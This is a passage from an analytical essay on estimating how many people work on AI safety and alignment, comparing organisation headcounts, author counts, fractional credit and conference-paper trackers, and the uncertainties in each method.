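Longer author lists raise the number of authors even if the number of papers stays the same. In Li and colleagues' data, the average computer science paper on arXiv had 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.75 in 2023–2025. Some of the increase may reflect larger projects that need more people. Teams may also be giving credit for smaller contributions, which would make the number of authors grow faster than the amount of work.

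*Fractional credit* adjusts for this by giving each author of a paper with *n* authors 1/*n* of a paper. Newman's weights for coauthorship ties divide credit similarly, but between pairs of people. Li and colleagues found that an average author appeared on 2.36 papers a year in 2023–2025, up from 1.54 in 2010–2012. The average author's fractional credit fell from 0.58 papers to 0.50 because author lists grew faster than the number of papers per author.

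The credit on each paper adds up to 1, so the total credit for a field equals its number of papers. This gives *P* = *A* × *Q*, where *P* is the number of papers, *A* the number of authors and *Q* the average credit per author. Fractional credit can show how output is divided between people, but not how much time they spent.

To estimate labour, an analyst divides the number of papers by the number a full-time researcher produces in a year, and this rate can change quickly. Among people who published in both 2021 and 2025, average credit rose from 0.70 papers a year to 0.99. If full-time researchers' output rose by the same proportion, an analyst who kept using the 2021 figure would overestimate the 2025 workforce by about 41%. Li and colleagues suggest that AI tools may partly explain the widening differences in output between authors, but they did not test this.

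### Staff who never publish

The author count leaves out people who work on a subject without appearing on a paper, including some engineers and managers, new doctoral students, and researchers whose employers keep their work private.

People in companies also seem to publish less regularly. Ioannidis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 authors who had published every year and 10,000 who had not. Industry employed 1.5% of the first sample and at least 6.5% of the second. They note that companies often value other results more than papers. This comparison covers only people with at least one paper, so it can't be used to estimate how many people in companies have never published.

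The number of unpublished researchers per author also varies between fields. *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients* compared five fields and found that the share of doctorate recipients who publish was highest in astrophysics and lowest in economics. The paper suggests that large teams are more likely to include students as authors. An analyst therefore cannot apply one field's ratio to another. Staff lists or counts by organisation are better evidence.

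### Four ways to estimate labour

The invented research group from the start shows how four methods of turning authors into FTEs can differ. Its members did 3.2 FTEs of work on the subject in 2026. Suppose they published three relevant papers that year:

- one by the professor, the postdoctoral researcher and the statistician;
- one by the professor, the postdoctoral researcher and a student;
- one by the professor and the postdoctoral researcher.

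Across all subjects, the professor published 12 papers that year and the statistician published five. The postdoctoral researcher and the student published only the papers listed above.

| Person | Actual FTEs | At least two papers | Fractional credit | Share of output | Survey of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 0.2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 1 |
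| Engineer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student with a paper | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student without a paper | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistician | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 3.2 | 2 | 3 | 2.45 | 1.7 |

A two-paper minimum counts the professor as a full-time worker and excludes both students. The rule is easy to apply to thousands of people, but it measures the number of regular authors rather than FTEs.

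Fractional credit comes closest to the true total, but only by luck, since it gives the professor almost six times her actual share of the work and the engineer none. The estimate also assumes that one FTE produces one paper a year. At 0.7 papers a year, it would be 4.3 FTEs.

Share of output is accurate for the professor, because her papers happen to reflect how she divides her time. It overcounts the student, whose only paper is on the subject although he spends half his time on other things. It also counts the statistician's work in the year the paper appeared rather than the year she did it.

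Of these methods, only a survey of how people spend their time measures labour directly. In this group, the authors all answer correctly, but the survey gives the lowest total because nobody asked the engineer or the unpublished student. A survey could also make the average share of time too high, because people who care most about a subject may be more likely to reply.

Payroll data would include staff who have not published, but FTEs on a payroll usually measure contracted hours across all duties. *There are alternatives*, a study of staffing in German universities, describes a typical institute with 52 employees and 44 FTEs. The FTE figure accounts for part-time contracts but doesn't show how much of that time goes to teaching or to any particular research subject.

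The most complete approach is to survey a random sample of authors and also ask the heads of their groups how much work unpublished staff do. The estimate is then

FTEs = number of authors × average share of time × (1 + *u*),

where *u* is the amount of unpublished staff's work for each unit of work by authors. In the invented group, the four authors spend an average of 0.425 of their time on the subject, and *u* is 1.5/1.7, or 0.88. This gives 4 × 0.425 × 1.88 = 3.2 FTEs. Asking only group heads about unpublished staff avoids counting the same engineer several times, but the survey would still miss organisations where nobody publishes.

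## Estimates of how many people do alignment work

In most of the main published estimates of how many people do alignment work, one person lists organisations and guesses how many people at each work on AI safety. None of the main estimates comes from a survey of how people spend their time. Stephen McAleese made such a list of organisations for *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) and a longer one for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Hilton averaged three estimates, and Olson tallied safety staff at four companies. Roytburg and Miller's conference data and a tracker of conference papers from July 2026 give figures for authors and papers.

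| Source and date | Unit | What it covers | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, September 2022 | FTEs | Reducing existential risk from AI | Guess for each organisation, plus people outside them | 277 technical, 86 non-technical |
| Hilton, January 2023 | FTEs | Direct work on existential risk from AI | Average of three estimates | About 400 (90% interval 200–1,000) |
| McAleese, September 2025 | FTEs | AI safety, including policy and advocacy | Guess for each organisation | 604 technical, 500 non-technical |
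| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | Authors with at least two papers, 2020–2025 | AI safety | Keywords and a language model, 12 conferences | 3,561 |
| Olson, March 2026 | Full-time staff | AI safety, undefined | Rough tally at four companies | About 373 |
| *PSA*, June 2026 | People | Aligning superintelligence | Naming known groups | Almost nobody |
| Conference tracker, July 2026 | Papers, 2019–2026 | AI safety | Language model, three conferences | 2,328 |

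In 2022 McAleese used "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably for work on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. His 2025 list also includes companies that protect AI systems from attack and groups that test what models can do, so only *PSA* covers alignment alone.

Olson's tally is the newest headcount, but it leaves out universities, governments and non-profits. There seems to be no count of the whole field newer than September 2025. A spring 2026 review of hiring in AI safety lists a reliable 2026 figure among the information that someone should publish.

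### Counting staff at AI safety organisations

For the 2025 list, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. He made what he called an intuitive guess at each organisation's FTEs, based on its team page, LinkedIn and published work.

The first version gave 620 active technical FTEs at 68 organisations and 489 non-technical FTEs at 45. It listed Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. When a reader asked, McAleese said this was a mistake. The corrected version lists Apart Research once, with 30 FTEs, and gives totals of 604 technical FTEs at 67 organisations and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49.

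The duplicate barely changed the total, but figures of 10, 40 and 30 for one organisation show how rough the guesses can be. The estimates for the large AI companies affect the total more. The list gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, or 85 together. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40.

Olson's figures are much higher. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of her column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat places roughly 200 of them at OpenAI, more than 13 times the figure on McAleese's list.

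Different definitions could explain that gap, which is probably too large to come from six months of hiring. McAleese counted teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and estimated their size partly from their research. Mentat notes that Olson's column doesn't define "safety", so her count might include policy staff or people who handle abuse of the companies' products. Replacing the 85 FTEs with the 373 staff Olson counted would raise the technical total from 604 to 892.

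An academic who works on technical safety objected that the list counts people at AI safety organisations and so misses many whose employers don't use that label, including some who work on safety full time. He suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at "responsible AI" centres in the United States. He also expected some overcounting, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but he thought the undercount was larger.

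McAleese agreed that he was using staff at these organisations as a proxy for the field. As an example of someone his list would leave out, he described a language model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. He said he might add a category for such people. The corrected technical list still has only one group at a Chinese institution, a Peking University team with 10 FTEs.

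The non-technical list has clearer signs of overcounting. It counts 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, whose research also covers ethics and the humanities. Someone who works there estimated that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks the list covers, which would be about six FTEs.

How an organisation is labelled can also affect which papers are listed. The compilers of an earlier safety database included a robustness paper with DeepMind coauthors but left out another from the same year by the same first author, which had four times as many citations and no DeepMind coauthors. A count of authors from that database would have favoured people who worked with a known safety team.

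### Why the past keeps getting bigger

In a 2025 analysis, McAleese estimated that technical FTEs grew 21% a year, based on a curve fitted to the years since 2010. He had no staff figures for most of those years, so he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. His data therefore include 30 safety FTEs at DeepMind from 2010, the year it was founded.

A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people then worked on existential risk from AI. The list adds up to 56 FTEs for that year, more than half of them at DeepMind, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from zero, which gave growth of 28% a year.

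The two lists allow two more calculations of recent growth:

| Comparison | Technical FTEs in 2022 | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals from the 2022 and 2025 lists | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| The 2025 list only, with every organisation at its current size | 386 | 604 | 16% |

The first rate is probably too high because the second list is more complete. For example, the second list includes eight university groups, with 70 FTEs between them, that already existed in 2022 but were not on the first list. The second rate is probably too low because it assumes older organisations already had their 2025 staff numbers in 2022.

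The lists also differ in how they count people outside organisations. The first version of the 2022 list counted the Alignment Forum as an organisation. A commenter pointed out that most of its leading authors worked for organisations already on the list, so the list counted them twice. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted on the forum in about six months and kept only those who did not work for a listed organisation. This gave 80 independent researchers, students and trainees, 29% of the technical total. The 2025 list has no row for this group and names only two individuals, so it may be missing part of the community counted in 2022.

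Another commenter noticed that each new analysis raised the figures for earlier years. He argued that if this happens again, the true number could be 50% to 100% higher than the current total, or about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese said the figures rose because he had added organisations and had stopped assuming that they started small. Only the added organisations suggest that people are missing from today's total, so the revisions alone are weak evidence for an undercount as large as 100%, and the missing academics are better evidence.

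Figures from training programmes are also a sign that the list is incomplete or going out of date. The 2026 review of hiring forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships that year, more than three times the number of FTEs on the technical list. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work on AI safety. Other programmes may place a far smaller share of their fellows, and some fellows attend more than one programme. But if even a quarter of the 2026 fellows took full-time jobs in the field, they would add 500 to 625 FTEs in a year.

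### Averaging three estimates

In January 2023 Hilton combined three lists to make his estimate depend less on any one. He counted only people working directly on existential risk, leaving out those still training and those whose work might help indirectly.

| Starting point | Technical FTEs (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
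| Leech's method | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

He took the geometric mean of the three figures by multiplying them and taking the cube root. This gives about 312 technical FTEs and 107 others, or 419 in total, which he rounded to 400. An ordinary average would give 458, because the 580 would have more influence.

AI Watch is a database of people and organisations in the field, compiled by Issa Rice. In 2020 it listed 778 people, but many worked on other risks or were no longer active, and its last big update had been in 2018. Hilton used its counts of staff and researchers at each organisation to estimate how many FTEs worked there. He warned that the result would be too low if organisations were missing, and too high if the database counted people twice or still listed people who had left.

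The second starting point included academics outside the usual safety organisations, which helps explain its higher figure. Its author, Gavin Leech, had also compiled a headcount by organisation, which some readers thought was too high. One critic found that it listed 40 people for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, although the institute's website showed nine research staff. Leech replied that people with connections there had told him it had many more staff than the website showed. He had counted doctoral students at another centre.

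The three estimates are not independent. A commenter on McAleese's 2022 post noted that an earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 300 people seemed to rest only on AI Watch. McAleese had compared his total with that figure, and Hilton then combined AI Watch with McAleese's list. If the lists omit the same people, averaging the estimates won't correct for the omission.

Hilton's estimate of 400 people replaced the earlier figure of 300. He attributed the increase to better estimation rather than growth in the field. The earlier figure had taken three or four hours to produce, and the new one took about two days. A graph of both figures would show an increase of a third that came only from the change in method.

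He also estimated about 770 FTEs in complementary roles, such as support staff, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357. Including them would almost triple the total.

### Academics in neighbouring fields

Leech (2020) argued for counting more academics in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, because people who study current AI systems sometimes produce work that helps with alignment, even if they never mention alignment. Examples include methods for inferring what people want from their behaviour, and training models on inputs designed to fool them.

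Leech began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant to aligning very advanced AI:

relevant share = *c* × *a* × *b* + *s* × *b*.

Here *c* is the share of AI research that makes systems more capable, *a* is the share of that research that also helps with near-term safety, *s* is the share of AI research devoted to near-term safety, and *b* is the share of near-term safety work that also helps with long-term alignment. Finally, he reduced the result by 80%, assuming that a unit of this work is worth a fifth as much as work aimed directly at the problem.

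Small changes to these guesses change the estimate a lot. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, *c* is 80% and *s* is 5%. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 10%, the relevant work equals that of 810 people, or 162 after the reduction. Doubling both *a* and *b* raises the final figure to 468. Leech had high confidence that the contribution was notable, but low confidence in his numbers.

Several readers thought Leech had still overvalued academic work. One argued that alignment needs focused attention, and that dedicated groups did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He noted that Leech had named nine useful academic results from two decades, but considered two results from dedicated groups in 2019 alone more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only examples he had happened to come across.

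Another reader wondered how much less useful research is when the researchers don't have the larger risk in mind. He could imagine a loss of only 10%, but would not have been surprised by 98%. In the first example above, these losses would reduce the estimate of 810 people to 729 or about 16.

Others accepted that neighbouring work helps but doubted that it made AI safety less neglected than other causes. Biologists who study animals help people working on animal welfare, for instance, but few people would count them all as part of that field. If every cause gets similar help from outside, counting that help raises all the totals without changing which cause is most neglected.

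Leech later summed up his post with "I think the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". His method estimates how much useful work gets done, which helps in deciding what else is needed. But it gives little information about how many people consider themselves part of the alignment field.

### Growth outside the listed organisations

The conference tracker can be used to check how much of the research comes from known safety organisations. Its builders had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to mid-2026. The model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. The share of accepted papers classed this way rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

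The builders then checked the safety papers' acknowledgments and their authors' employers against a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model verify each match.

| Safety papers | 2019 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a link to a listed organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30 times |
| With no such link | 4 | 804 | 201 times |
| All | 9 | 954 | 106 times |

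The 2026 column covers only two of the three conferences and leaves out 45 papers whose full text the builders could not retrieve. The 2019 figures are also very small, so the exact multiples mean little. But the listed groups' share fell from more than half to about 16%, even though they published far more papers than before.

A list of organisations misses growth when its coverage falls. In general,

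measured growth = true growth × later recall ÷ earlier recall.

Here the 106-fold increase appears as a 30-fold increase because recall fell from 56% to 16%. Staff counts could understate growth in the same way. If McAleese's lists covered half of all technical safety work in 2022 and a third in 2025, the increase from 277 to 604 FTEs would reflect true growth of about 48% a year, rather than the 30% a year that the counts show.

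The difference is probably smaller than it appears from the papers, because many authors outside the listed organisations may write only one safety paper. The search for links could also miss a programme mentioned deep in an appendix, and the list of organisations was incomplete.

Conferences also underrepresent some of the dedicated groups' work. The tracker includes only 27 papers on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, and nine on *AI control*, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned. Much work on these subjects appears in forum posts and reports, so the listed groups' true share of safety research is probably higher than 16%.

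### How much of the total is alignment

McAleese's 2025 list puts each organisation in a single category, so it can't separate alignment from the rest of AI safety. It lists all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, although the company also works on other safety topics. It lists the UK AI Security Institute's 50 technical FTEs under "evals" (tests of AI systems), although the institute had an alignment team.

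In June 2026, researchers from that team and people from Timaeus, a small group listed under interpretability, founded a non-profit called Sequent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that Sequent aims to develop alignment methods that give more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Adding Sequent to the 2025 list without adjusting the rows for that team and Timaeus would count its founders twice.

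The total is very small under the narrowest definition. *PSA* names Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and the Alignment Research Center among the groups that work directly on aligning superintelligence. McAleese's list gives the Alignment Research Center four FTEs and the organisations under agent foundations eight in total. The post's writers were unsure exactly which work to count. A commenter objected that building model organisms of misalignment, AI systems deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it, might be one of the best ways to work on alignment.

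The tracker's topics provide a rough way to estimate a middle figure:

| Topics counted as alignment | Papers | Share of safety papers | Same share of 604 FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave as intended, and scalable oversight | 621 | 27% | about 160 |
| The same, plus interpretability | 1,278 | 55% | about 330 |

The second result fits the estimate of "a few hundred" from the commenter on *PSA* who also counted supervision and interpretability. This is weak support, because labour may not be divided between topics as papers are. Dedicated organisations may also put more effort into alignment than the average conference author.

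### Comparing FTEs with authors

Roytburg and Miller's count of 3,561 repeat authors with safety-only or mixed output would be consistent with about 600 FTEs if those authors spent an average of 17% of their time on AI safety, a little less than one day a week. The original total of 620 FTEs also gives about 17%.

The result depends on which authors the analyst includes:

| Authors, 2020–2025 | Number | Average share of time that gives 604 FTEs |
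|---|---|---|
| Safety-only, at least two papers | 1,233 | 49% |
| Safety-only or mixed, at least two papers | 3,561 | 17% |
| Safety-only or mixed, any number of papers | 13,426 | 4.5% |

An average of 17% is plausible for a group that includes professors with many projects and students who have since changed subject. But the 3,561 authors published at some point in a six-year period, while the FTE figure is for September 2025. If only half of them were still active in 2025, that half would have to spend an average of 34% of their time on safety.

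The definitions also differ. Roytburg and Miller included work on making specialised models robust, much of which falls outside McAleese's list. His list includes engineers who never publish and people whose work appears only on forums. If these engineers and forum writers did a third of the listed work, the authors' average share would fall from 17% to about 11%.

The calculation also assumes that the 604 FTEs include all the safety work done by the 3,561 authors, which is unlikely. About a quarter of the tracker's safety papers are linked to a listed organisation or funder. If the same were true of authors, the 604 FTEs would cover only about 890 of them, who would spend an average of 68% of their time on safety. If the other 2,670 spent 17% of their time on it, they would add about 450 FTEs, for a total of around 1,050.

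The match at 17% therefore shows only that the two figures can be compatible, not that either is correct, because an analyst could make almost any two totals agree by choosing a suitable share of time. A survey of a few hundred randomly chosen authors would test the 17% share directly.

### What this means for claims about neglect

Some arguments compare the number of safety researchers with the number of other people in AI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) estimated that there were at least 100,000 AI researchers, about 300 for every researcher working on the safety of *AGI* (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

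This comparison uses a broad count of people and a narrow count of specialists. Using the 3,561 repeat authors instead would give a ratio of about 28 to 1, though many of them worked on safety only part of the time. The larger number is also questionable, since McAleese would count only people who advance the best existing systems as capabilities researchers, and he thought there were far fewer than 100,000 of them.

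Some conclusions can hold even if the estimates are far off. Hilton argued that a change from 300 to 400 FTEs made little difference to his advice because the field would be highly neglected either way. Leech also thought that AI safety remained neglected relative to its importance, even after including academics. But under the logarithmic model of progress, if the field were twice as large as the list suggests, a newcomer's estimated contribution would be half as large.

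A field that grows 16% a year doubles in 4.7 years, and one that grows 30% a year doubles in 2.6 years. A student starting a four-year doctorate could therefore expect to graduate into a field 1.8 times its present size at the lower rate, or 2.9 times at the higher rate.

One commenter compared the list's 21% growth with his own estimate of 30% to 40% a year for capabilities research, and suggested that safety was growing more slowly. The comparison is inconclusive because the list underestimates growth by giving old organisations their current size in earlier years and by missing newer work outside them.

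### What a coauthorship snowball would add and miss

A snowball search that started from well-known alignment authors would find a different set of people from McAleese's list:

| Group | McAleese's 2025 list | Coauthorship snowball |
|---|---|---|
| Company researchers who publish | Included, perhaps too few | Finds most of them early |
| Academics who write with those researchers | Some | Finds many |
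| Academics who write only with each other | Few | Needs a seed in each group |
| Researchers in China | One technical group | Finds mainly those with coauthors abroad |
| Independent researchers | Two named individuals | Finds only those with coauthored papers |
| New fellows and doctoral students | Coverage unclear | Finds them after their first joint paper |
| Engineers who never publish | Included in principle | Misses them |
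| Governance and advocacy staff | On the separate non-technical list | Finds few |
| People who helped with one paper | Mostly left out | Adds many, unless a test removes them |

Academics would probably be the largest group added. Google DeepMind staff are coauthors on 107 of the tracker's safety papers, but the tracker lists DeepMind as the lead on only 42 of them. Many of the others were led by teams elsewhere, so following those coauthorship links would extend the search beyond the company to universities and fellowship programmes.

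The search would still miss some of the people most clearly committed to alignment, such as those who develop theory alone and post it on the Alignment Forum. An analyst would have to add forum authors separately.

Capture–recapture could help estimate how many publishing researchers are missing from both sources. McAleese's spreadsheet gives only totals, so an analyst would first have to collect names from each organisation's staff page. Even then, the estimate would probably be too low, because both lists favour people at well-known safety organisations. Taking some seeds from the 804 safety papers in 2026 with no link to a listed organisation would make the snowball sample less dependent on those organisations.
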